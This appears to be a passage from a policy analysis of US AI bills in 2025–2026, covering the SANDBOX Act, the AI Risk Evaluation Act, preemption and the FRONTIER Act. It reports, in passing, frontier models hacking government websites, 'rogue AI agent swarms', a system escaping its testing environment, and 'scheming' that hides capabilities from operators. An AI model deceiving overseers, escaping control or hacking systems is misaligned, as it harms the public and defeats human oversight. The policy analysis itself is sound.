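Cruz presented the bill as a way to beat China and spread American values. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, he warned that if China won, the world risked "an order built on surveillance and coercion". The release listed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce among the bill's supporters. It also cited precedents, including a British sandbox for financial technology in 2016 and a Utah sandbox in 2021 that was open to all industries. More than 50 countries had tried sandboxes in financial services. These examples show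 that governments can run sandboxes, but most were much narrower than the one Cruz proposed.

Cruz told critics who expected companies to escape regulation that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." The second claim is wrong about his bill. While a waiver lasted, no agency could punish the company for breaking the waived rule, and a waiver that covered criminal penalties would protect it from those too. A competitor that broke the same rule without using AI could still face a fine.

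Democrats on the committee were wary of giving the White House so much control. Maria Cantwell asked Kratsios whether he had in mind an "AI Czar" who would be "waving a wand every day saying no and yes". He answered, "No, no, that sits with the agencies." He was describing the administration's idea of a sandbox, but under Cruz's bill his own office, OSTP, would have the final word on appeals. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat whose state had just launched its own AI sandbox, doubted that OSTP was the right place for a federal one, "if we need one at all".

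Some critics went further, warning in a news report headlined *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump* that companies might pay to avoid safety laws. Bribery would remain a crime. Favouritism is the more realistic danger, since an official whom the president can dismiss at will could overrule an agency on behalf of a particular company. The bill offers some protection, since courts could review decisions and OSTP would have to give Congress all materials related to the programme, though only once a year.

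The bill's definitions of risk are a more specific weakness. "Economic damage" means physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, so it might not cover an unfair loan denial. A health and safety risk must be "likely" to injure or kill someone, so a small chance of a very large disaster, which is the main worry about frontier models, might not be enough grounds for an agency to refuse a waiver.

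### Compulsory tests at the Energy Department

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), applies to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 operations for commercial use. A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start the training run. The bill has no revenue test, so a small firm that substantially modified a very large open model would have the same duties as the company that built it.

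Under the U.S. Senate text, a developer must take part in a new testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over whatever the department needs for it, which may include the model's code, training data and parameters. Nobody may release a covered model, even as open source, without meeting these duties. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, whereas Mitt Romney's 2024 bill capped fines at $1 million a day.

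The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would try to get round a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expected real attackers to use. Where feasible, independent experts would carry out classified assessments too. The purpose would be to estimate how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that covers five things:

- a loss of human control over the system
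- a risk that foreign adversaries or terrorists will use it as a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators, for instance by hiding what it can do
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"

An attempt at any of these would also count. Romney's bill had covered only certain weapons and cyberattacks. The broader list reflects more of what worried Hawley and Blumenthal, but parts of it would be very hard to measure. Testers could check whether a model can do an accountant's work, but not how many accountants would lose their jobs. The definition of lost control is also so loose that it would include a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French.

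Within 360 days of the bill's enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and any new office or agency needed to run them. It would also outline ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing automatically. Separately, the programme would develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence". The bill defines this as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and alter itself in ways that might escape human control.

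The two senators had wanted licensing in their 2023 framework, but under the bill the department would study it instead. If the programme took the full 90 days to open, the first plan would be based on about nine months of testing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### A test with no pass mark

S. 2938 sets no standard that a model must meet. A developer that took part and supplied everything the department asked for could release a model that had done badly on every test. The bill gives the department no power to approve or reject a model, although the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that developers would have to submit their models for "testing and approval".

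The mistake is understandable, because the bill is unclear about when a developer has done enough to comply. It sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't specify whether a company may release a model before they are finished. If the department decided that taking part meant waiting for the results, a slow test could delay a harmless model's release for months.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about security rules, accepted that the bill gave the department no regulatory power. But it argued that compulsory disclosure, backed by fines, made the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. The bill probably does lead toward regulation, since its stated purpose is to gather evidence for future federal oversight, but this outcome is not certain because Congress would have to pass another law.

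The blog also noted that the bill provided no new funding. This is a serious problem for a programme that would need expert staff and a lot of computing power. Epoch AI had projected that about 30 models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027, and the department would have had to test them with money meant for other work.

Giving the government a model's parameters creates a security risk, because anyone who stole its copy could run the model. The Energy Department is a sensible choice in this respect, since its laboratories already guard nuclear secrets, but the bill contains no specific rules for protecting what companies send.

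The lack of a pass mark helps answer the common objection that AI testing is still unreliable. Kratsios told the subcommittee that the science of evaluating AI was "certainly not advanced enough", and Zoe Lofgren had made the same point against California's SB 1047. An unreliable test does much less damage if no model has to pass it, and testers may learn to write better tests with practice. However, a company may legally release a model that the government believes to be dangerous.

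The tests would be classified and the bill does not require the department to publish the results, so the public might never see them. Yet in a release from Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley said the bill would leave "Congress and the American people" better informed, and Blumenthal said it would give the public the information it needed to benefit from AI. Congress would learn more, but what the public learned would depend on what officials chose to release.

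Blumenthal's main reason for the bill was that companies had rushed out unsafe products that "often lack basic due diligence and testing". FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the bill and said that if AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needed to "get serious about federal oversight". In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the bill "an exciting step" and found only a handful of small problems. The institute's head had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. The White House was meanwhile warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025).

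### One model under both bills

Suppose a company is about to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It plans to sell the model as a chatbot, along with a version that flies drones along power lines to look for damage. Nobody will be watching the drones, but an FAA rule requires an operator to keep them in sight.

| | SANDBOX Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the training run | No duties | The company must join the testing programme |
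| Selling the chatbot | No duties; it may seek a waiver if a federal rule is in the way | It must be in compliance with the programme first |
| Selling the drone version | It may ask for a waiver of the FAA rule | Same as for the chatbot, and the FAA rule still applies |
| Information for the government | Regular reports on customers, risks and harm, if it gets a waiver | Code, training data and parameters, if the department asks |
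| Refusing to take part | It follows the existing rules | At least $1 million a day, and no lawful release |
| A dangerous fault | It must report harm that occurs and could lose the waiver | The department reports the risk to the company, which may still release the model |

Under the SANDBOX Act, the company could expect an answer on its drones within 149 days, or about five months. OSTP would have 14 days to forward the application, the FAA 90 days to decide, and OSTP another 45 to provide the agreement. If the FAA refused, OSTP would have 60 days to rule on an appeal. There would be little to waive for the chatbot, because no federal rule in 2025 required a developer to test a frontier model before release.

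Congress could have passed both bills without contradiction, because they addressed different problems that could both be real. Cruz was concerned with old rules that get in the way of new uses of AI, and Hawley and Blumenthal with models that no rule covered. A company could not have used the sandbox to escape the Energy Department's tests, because a statute would require them, though it might have sought relief from the rules the department wrote to carry them out.

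### Hawley's case against the technology companies

Hawley disagrees with Cruz that the success of American AI companies is a success for the country. He explained why in a speech at the National Conservatism Conference on 4 September 2025, which his office excerpted in *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025). He argued that America rests on the worth and liberty of the "common man", and that AI was strengthening people who were already the most powerful in the world. He connected this with transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, and said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist."

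Hawley expected AI to put millions of people out of work, and cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He said truckers and cashiers were also at risk and warned of "a new kind of caste system", according to UnHerd (2025). Technology executives, however, have some interest in making their products sound powerful. Hawley's evidence about children was more concrete. He said Meta's internal documents had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual conversations" with children, and he blamed ChatGPT for a teenager's suicide. He wanted enforceable technical standards to protect minors, and suggested that chatbots might have to check users' ages.

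Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid economic growth, objected that Hawley had portrayed AI as mostly "a transhumanist plot by Silicon Valley elites". The complaint about the speech is reasonable, since many people build and use AI without wanting to transcend humanity. But his concerns about jobs and concentrated power do not depend on what anyone in Silicon Valley believes, because a few companies will have great power over other people if they come to do much of the country's work.

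Hawley does not reject AI altogether. In April 2025 he told a conference on competition that he wanted a "liberty and prosperity-enhancing" path, according to his office's *Hawley Calls for 'Liberty and Prosperity-Enhancing' Future at Tech Conference* (2025). His test was whether politicians could honestly tell blue-collar workers that AI would be good for them and their families. In a later speech, excerpted in *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, he promised to steer AI toward the welfare of families, children and labour.

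Democrats were more likely to argue that guardrails would help the industry. At the Commerce hearing, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin called for "clear guardrails that protect innovation", and Cantwell wanted standards partly so that companies could move fast and sell American technology abroad. That September, Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced a bill to let people sue over harm from AI products. Even the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement of it, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, included a promise that companies could "continue innovating". In his conference speech, Hawley worried less that unsafe products would hold the industry back than that the industry would succeed and leave ordinary people with less power. The usual warning about China is a weak reply to this, because a trucker who loses his job to an AI system gains little from the system being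 American.

The two groups also drew on different values. Hawley appealed to religion and self-government, saying that because there is only one God, Americans "allow no man or class of men to rule over us". Democrats at the hearing talked more about specific harms, such as leaks of personal data, antisemitic output from xAI's chatbot Grok, and deepfakes. Amy Klobuchar described a fake video of herself that had received more than a million views on X.

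Critics of the industry in both parties still had plenty in common. They worried about children, and Ed Markey sounded a lot like Hawley when he complained that data centres were raising families' electricity bills while technology companies benefited. The list of incidents in S. 2938 covers civil liberties and labour markets as well as terrorism and loss of control, so Hawley and Blumenthal each had something in it to defend.

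Hawley and Cruz both said they were protecting liberty. Cruz feared foreign governments that would use AI to control their citizens, while Hawley feared an American elite.

### The bills in 2026

AIP's tracking page for the SANDBOX Act lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction, even though Cruz chaired the committee that received it. By September 2026 he was negotiating an AI safety bill with Klobuchar and John Thune, as LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

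S. 2938 was stuck in the same committee. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their frontier models had hacked into other systems, including government websites. In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that the companies' products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their bill. They argued that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," as quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

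The incidents greatly strengthened the case for testing, because loss of control had been largely a prediction in 2025 and a year later companies were reporting examples. It is less clear whether S. 2938 would have prevented them. The department might have discovered earlier that a model was prone to hacking, but it could not have ordered the company to fix the problem. The ban on release applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so it would not stop a company from using a risky model internally.

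Many advocates of guardrails now wanted more than S. 2938 offered. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and examination of models before companies deployed them internally or externally. They also asked Congress to let states adopt stricter rules. The bill would not have displaced any state law, but it would have left binding standards for later.

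Republican leaders were not persuaded. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Solender reported that Johnson planned no action on AI before the House recessed until after the November elections. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said that China would do nothing to hinder AI. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for passing a law before the elections was "essentially shut".

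On 29 September Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump described as "morally binding". The next day Hawley held a hearing on rogue agents, which Roll Call covered in *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said there was a growing understanding that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments. Blumenthal, who had called the companies' White House promises of 2023 unenforceable, urged his colleagues to support S. 2938. Most of the other Republicans present stressed competition with China, including Joni Ernst of Iowa, who said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China."

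Hawley used the hearing to promote a different bill, which he introduced with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to both. Hawley argued that AI agents were products, so if one crashed a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that lawmakers had written hacking laws with human offenders in mind, and that these laws often require proof of intent. He recommended strict liability, under which a victim would not have to prove the developer was at fault.

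The liability bill was closer to what Hawley had wanted in 2023, when he asked why Congress did not let people sue. It would also not need a new testing programme. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and S. 2938 was meant to find dangerous models before anyone released them. In October Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee holding the bill, published principles for AI legislation that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). S. 2938 and the SANDBOX Act will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

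## Trading preemption for federal safety rules, November 2025 to December 2026

After the Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium, supporters of preemption still wanted a single national rulebook, but they could no longer expect Congress to block state laws without replacing them. They tried again to pass preemption in November 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed. President Trump then signed an order against state AI laws, but it could not repeal any of them. In 2026 members of both parties worked on a deal in which Congress would block some state laws and impose federal duties on frontier developers instead. Neither chamber had passed such a bill by early December 2026, and Democrats, who had just won the Senate, could ask for better terms.

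### The defence bill

Unlike the budget bill that carried the moratorium, the defence authorisation is not subject to the Byrd rule, so Republicans could have used it to ban state laws without tying the ban to broadband money. But the authorisation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore at least seven Democrats.

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in mid-November that Republicans were circulating preemption language again. House majority leader Steve Scalise wanted to put it in the defence bill, and Trump publicly urged Congress to do that or pass a separate law. Democrats objected, as did Republicans who had disliked the moratorium, including Josh Hawley and Florida governor Ron DeSantis. Scalise gave up on the defence bill in early December and said he would look for another. The leaders withdrew the idea before any vote,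 so nobody knows how many Republicans would have opposed it.

Some Republicans had sought a compromise that spared state laws on children and fraud. It would not have protected frontier safety laws such as New York's RAISE Act, and Trump was unlikely to soften towards those, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The RAISE Act's author, state assembly member Alex Bores, was running for Congress, and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, planned to spend millions of dollars on advertisements against him.

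### What Trump's order could do

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose the broadband money left over after they had paid for their networks, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to consider whether their existing powers overrode some state rules.

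None of this cancelled a state law. A president can direct federal officials, but only Congress, or an agency using authority Congress has given it, can override state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal statute, and the state could keep enforcing its law unless a court blocked it. One likely argument was that the law unduly burdened interstate commerce. The Supreme Court had made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers house pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states. The threat to grants was also limited, because a department may attach only the conditions allowed by the law authorizing the grants.

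The order could still discourage states from acting, because a legislator with a new AI bill now had to consider the cost of a federal lawsuit and the possible loss of a grant. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, nevertheless signed the RAISE Act later that month.

Trump's advisers evidently knew the order was not enough, because it also directed them to draft a law for Congress. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and state government purchasing, but not frontier safety laws. These exemptions dealt with some of the complaints that had defeated the moratorium.

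### The laws at stake in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release a new one. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they measure and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

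The company writes its own framework, however. California can punish a developer for breaking its promises but not for making weak ones.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Hochul agreed to sign only after lawmakers accepted amendments that brought the bill close to California's law. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

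CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that in other states, too, the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. This weakens the claim that state frontier laws are a heavy burden, at least on the companies they cover. It also weakens the patchwork argument, because a developer can use nearly the same documents in California and New York. The better argument for preemption is that any state can still pass a stricter law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that Illinois had just passed its own frontier bill.

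### How the trade took shape

Republicans needed Democratic votes to get preemption through the Senate, and Democrats needed Republican votes to pass federal duties. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, whose withdrawal had ended the 2025 compromise, put both in one bill, whose full name includes the goal of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The bill would impose a duty of care on AI developers, legally obliging them to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

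OpenAI also proposed a trade. Its blueprint of 2 June 2026 called for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the blueprint appeared the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

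This would be a very good deal for OpenAI. A company that already complies with SB 53 would have little more to do under a federal law that copied it, and would gain protection from any stricter law a state might otherwise pass. The public would gain less, mainly coverage of any developer that the state laws miss. A fair test of any trade is therefore how far the federal duties exceed what California and New York already require.

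The White House was offering much less. At the start of June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

### The draft of June 2026

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. Two more members from each party joined them, including Scott Peters, who had signed the 2024 letter asking Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 and leave the subject to Congress.

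Much of the draft's section on transparency followed SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the same $500 million revenue test, a published framework, a report with each new model, and the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents. But the draft went further than California. Large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, to check whether they followed their frameworks and whether the frameworks were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million a day. An employee punished for reporting a violation could get the job back with double back pay.

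The draft would also have written CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, into law with a budget of $100 million a year for three years. The 2024 House bill would have provided $10 million. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces these provisions to a new version of the Cantwell–Young bill, whose original version failed in December 2024.

In exchange, states could not have regulated AI model development for three years, though general laws and ordinary lawsuits would have survived. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the sponsors expected the bill to displace the frontier laws, California's law on disclosing training data, and part of its law on watermarks. Trahan's office called the treatment of the frontier laws "federalization", but the bill did not distinguish that from preemption.

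Rep. Lori Trahan's office argued that the states would keep a role, because their attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' confidential reports and could sue alongside the federal government. Its *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) said this would keep Washington from being "a single point of failure". This mattered to Democrats because a Trump administration that disliked safety rules might not enforce them.

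Industry, labour and civil society organisations all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which still considered it the best chance yet of significant federal action. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it turned the states' floor into a federal ceiling. His group was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that House Democrats' own commission on AI also criticised the draft.

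LawAI, the research group that had analysed the moratorium, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The sponsors' next version moved closer to LawAI's position on both points.

### Three tiers of duties in the FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes one sponsor praising the bill for letting small firms build new technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape". Another sponsor, quoted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that innovation and guardrails "are not opposites".

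The bill, from the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts companies into three tiers. A company in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower tiers.

- A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also, over three years, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, register with the government, hire an outside auditor every year, and send the department a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
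- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must hire a licensed verifier, which reports on the company at least every six months.

The spending test covers companies that the June draft would have left out. A laboratory that earned $20 million and spent $400 million on AI each year would count as large under the July bill, but would have been far below the June draft's revenue threshold. A laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would still avoid the heavier duties, because they apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and spending tests.

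The auditor checks whether a company keeps the commitments in its framework, and the verifier judges whether those commitments are good enough. The verifier's judgment, which no official or outside reviewer can make under SB 53, is the main thing the public would gain from the trade.

Under the bill's unusual standard, a developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A more useful model can therefore be more dangerous and still pass. If two models were equally likely to help someone start an epidemic, a verifier might approve the one that also sped up medical research and fail the other. Economists would find that sensible, but the people exposed to the risk may not be the ones who benefit. The bill also gives no method for comparing a small chance of mass death with a likely gain in productivity, although the department could write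 one into its rules.

Verifiers might also be lenient to win business, because each company chooses which one to hire. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry, and the department must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved prove inadequately protected. But an injured person could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a careless verifier would risk losing only its licence.

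### The power to stop a model

The summary of the June draft lists no power to stop a dangerous model. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers training and internal use as well as release, so it would apply to a model that had escaped its developer's control before any customer had used it. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, S. 2938, would not cover such a model.

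1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after that to rule.
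4. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, and may renew it for as long as the danger lasts.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took all 30 days to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order. No court could review the provisional order until then, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose six weeks of sales over a mistake, which is a real cost, but much smaller than that of making every model wait for approval. Anyone who broke an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the breach was wilful.

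The bill also restricts the president. No federal official could limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except as the bill allows, and a developer could sue to stop an official who tried. Companies that fear arbitrary intervention have some reason to want this part of the bill.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out a gap between the incidents the government would learn about and those it could act on. Companies would have to report the theft of a model, a loss of control, or a model that deceived its developer in a way that showed increased danger, even if nobody was hurt. But the Secretary could intervene only if there was a prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

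| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Licensed verifiers | Annual audits; licensed verifiers for the largest |
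| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Usual maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day | $1 million a day per violation |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | None listed | Emergency orders |
| Effect on state law | Not applicable | Not applicable | Blocks rules on model development for three years | Blocks rules on three subjects, with no end date |

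### What the states would give up

The July bill would stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk obligations on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws. California's training data law would probably survive because it does not address catastrophic risk. But the July bill's preemption would be permanent, while the June draft's would have ended after three years.

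Those three areas cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require but, read literally, exclude the strictest kind of state law. A state could not make a developer publish a safety framework, but it could perhaps forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or make developers pay for any catastrophe their models caused, because neither rule is about disclosure, audits or reports. The sponsors may have intended this gap. If they did not, a court would have to decide whether the bill's other provisions implied a broader ban.

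The timing also favours the companies. Nothing in the bill delays preemption, so the state duties could end on the day it became law, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. Verification would start even later. The department would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have a year after the first licence to hire one. Even if the department met its deadline and issued a licence at once, those developers could wait about 18 months before hiring a verifier. Congress could fix this by making preemption start when the federal duties do.

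Joint enforcement also has a weakness. State attorneys general could sue, but a federal suit over the same violation would halt theirs. A federal Attorney General who disliked the law could file a case and settle it on lenient terms, which might prevent the states from pursuing that violation further.

The narrower preemption won over some critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases, an archive of members' press statements. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, also had doubts about the draft but called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

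Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted that the bill was an improvement but still objected to preemption. It also complained that the new version gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The sponsors had kept only the parts of the draft that dealt with Commerce Department oversight, leaving out the protection for employees.

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, found a more basic fault. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would write the rules, license the verifiers and handle the incident reports, but the bill creates the position in a single line among its definitions. The bill authorises a fee to cover the cost of registration but no general budget for the work. Until Congress provided money and staff, preemption would benefit the companies more than the federal duties would benefit the public.

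LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, and lists no later action.

### The Senate's version

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated their own bill. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarised its terms in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, and the account came from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

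A duty of care would go further than the framework duties in SB 53, because a court could find a company's precautions inadequate even if the company had fully followed its own plan. Such a duty is close to the "reasonable care" that SB 1047 would have required, and would leave developers with the same uncertainty.

Cruz's part in the talks was surprising because he had opposed even voluntary standards in 2024 and in 2025 had invited Altman to condemn prior approval. He now wrote on X that he was working with the other two on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Limiting the subject to weapons made this easier to reconcile with his earlier views, as it had for the Republicans who joined Mitt Romney's bill. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold, which also mattered a great deal.

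They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any deal must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said the committee might hold a markup.

### The arguments of autumn 2026

Public warnings from AI company employees in early September drew more attention to all these proposals, but the Republican leadership did not change course. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation," an objection to overly burdensome rules that left open whether he would accept light ones. He did not say whether he considered the FRONTIER Act light or overly burdensome.

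In his online post calling the danger a "HOAX", Trump asked, according to Solender, when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Dick Durbin had been struck by much the same thing in 2023. The executives may believe what they say about the danger, or they may be asking for rules they can afford, an explanation that OpenAI's blueprint fits well. Either way, their calls for regulation are poor evidence that the danger is invented.

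Trump also complained that Google wanted to build a large plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. If that is true, it is a reason to reform building permits, but none of the frontier safety bills would make a data centre harder to build.

Other members had narrower ideas. Ted Lieu promoted a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to require companies to put a human-operated "kill switch" in their AI systems. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses that would also work on a federal framework. The caucus was a sensible addition to the debate, because both sides often spoke on behalf of small companies but the companies taking part were usually large.

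Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, rejected the terms of the trade. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. This is the most extreme version of the guardrails argument. If a technology might kill everyone, annual audits and reports within 72 hours are not much protection, so the bill restricts innovation on purpose.

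The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI systems already in use. The precursor list is vulnerable to this complaint because it covers abilities that lead to superintelligence, which useful products can also have. But a ban that waits for superintelligence itself may come too late. An American ban would also leave other countries free to continue unless they agreed to stop too. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), as a priority for the next Congress.

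### After the midterm elections

After winning in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas in the November elections, Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, up from 47, according to a letter published by Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026). John Hickenlooper wrote it on 19 November to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who were competing to be majority leader, and said AI was one reason their contest was so important.

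Hickenlooper wanted the next leader to have a plan ready on the first day, with outside testing of models, protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and clear rules to make companies accountable. He proposed a select committee on AI and asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement. His letter also asked how to promote competition and open-source innovation, and in 2023 he had defended privacy rules on the ground that they would help the AI economy grow. Because he was not hostile to the industry, his willingness to consider a ban suggests how far the debate had moved among Democrats.

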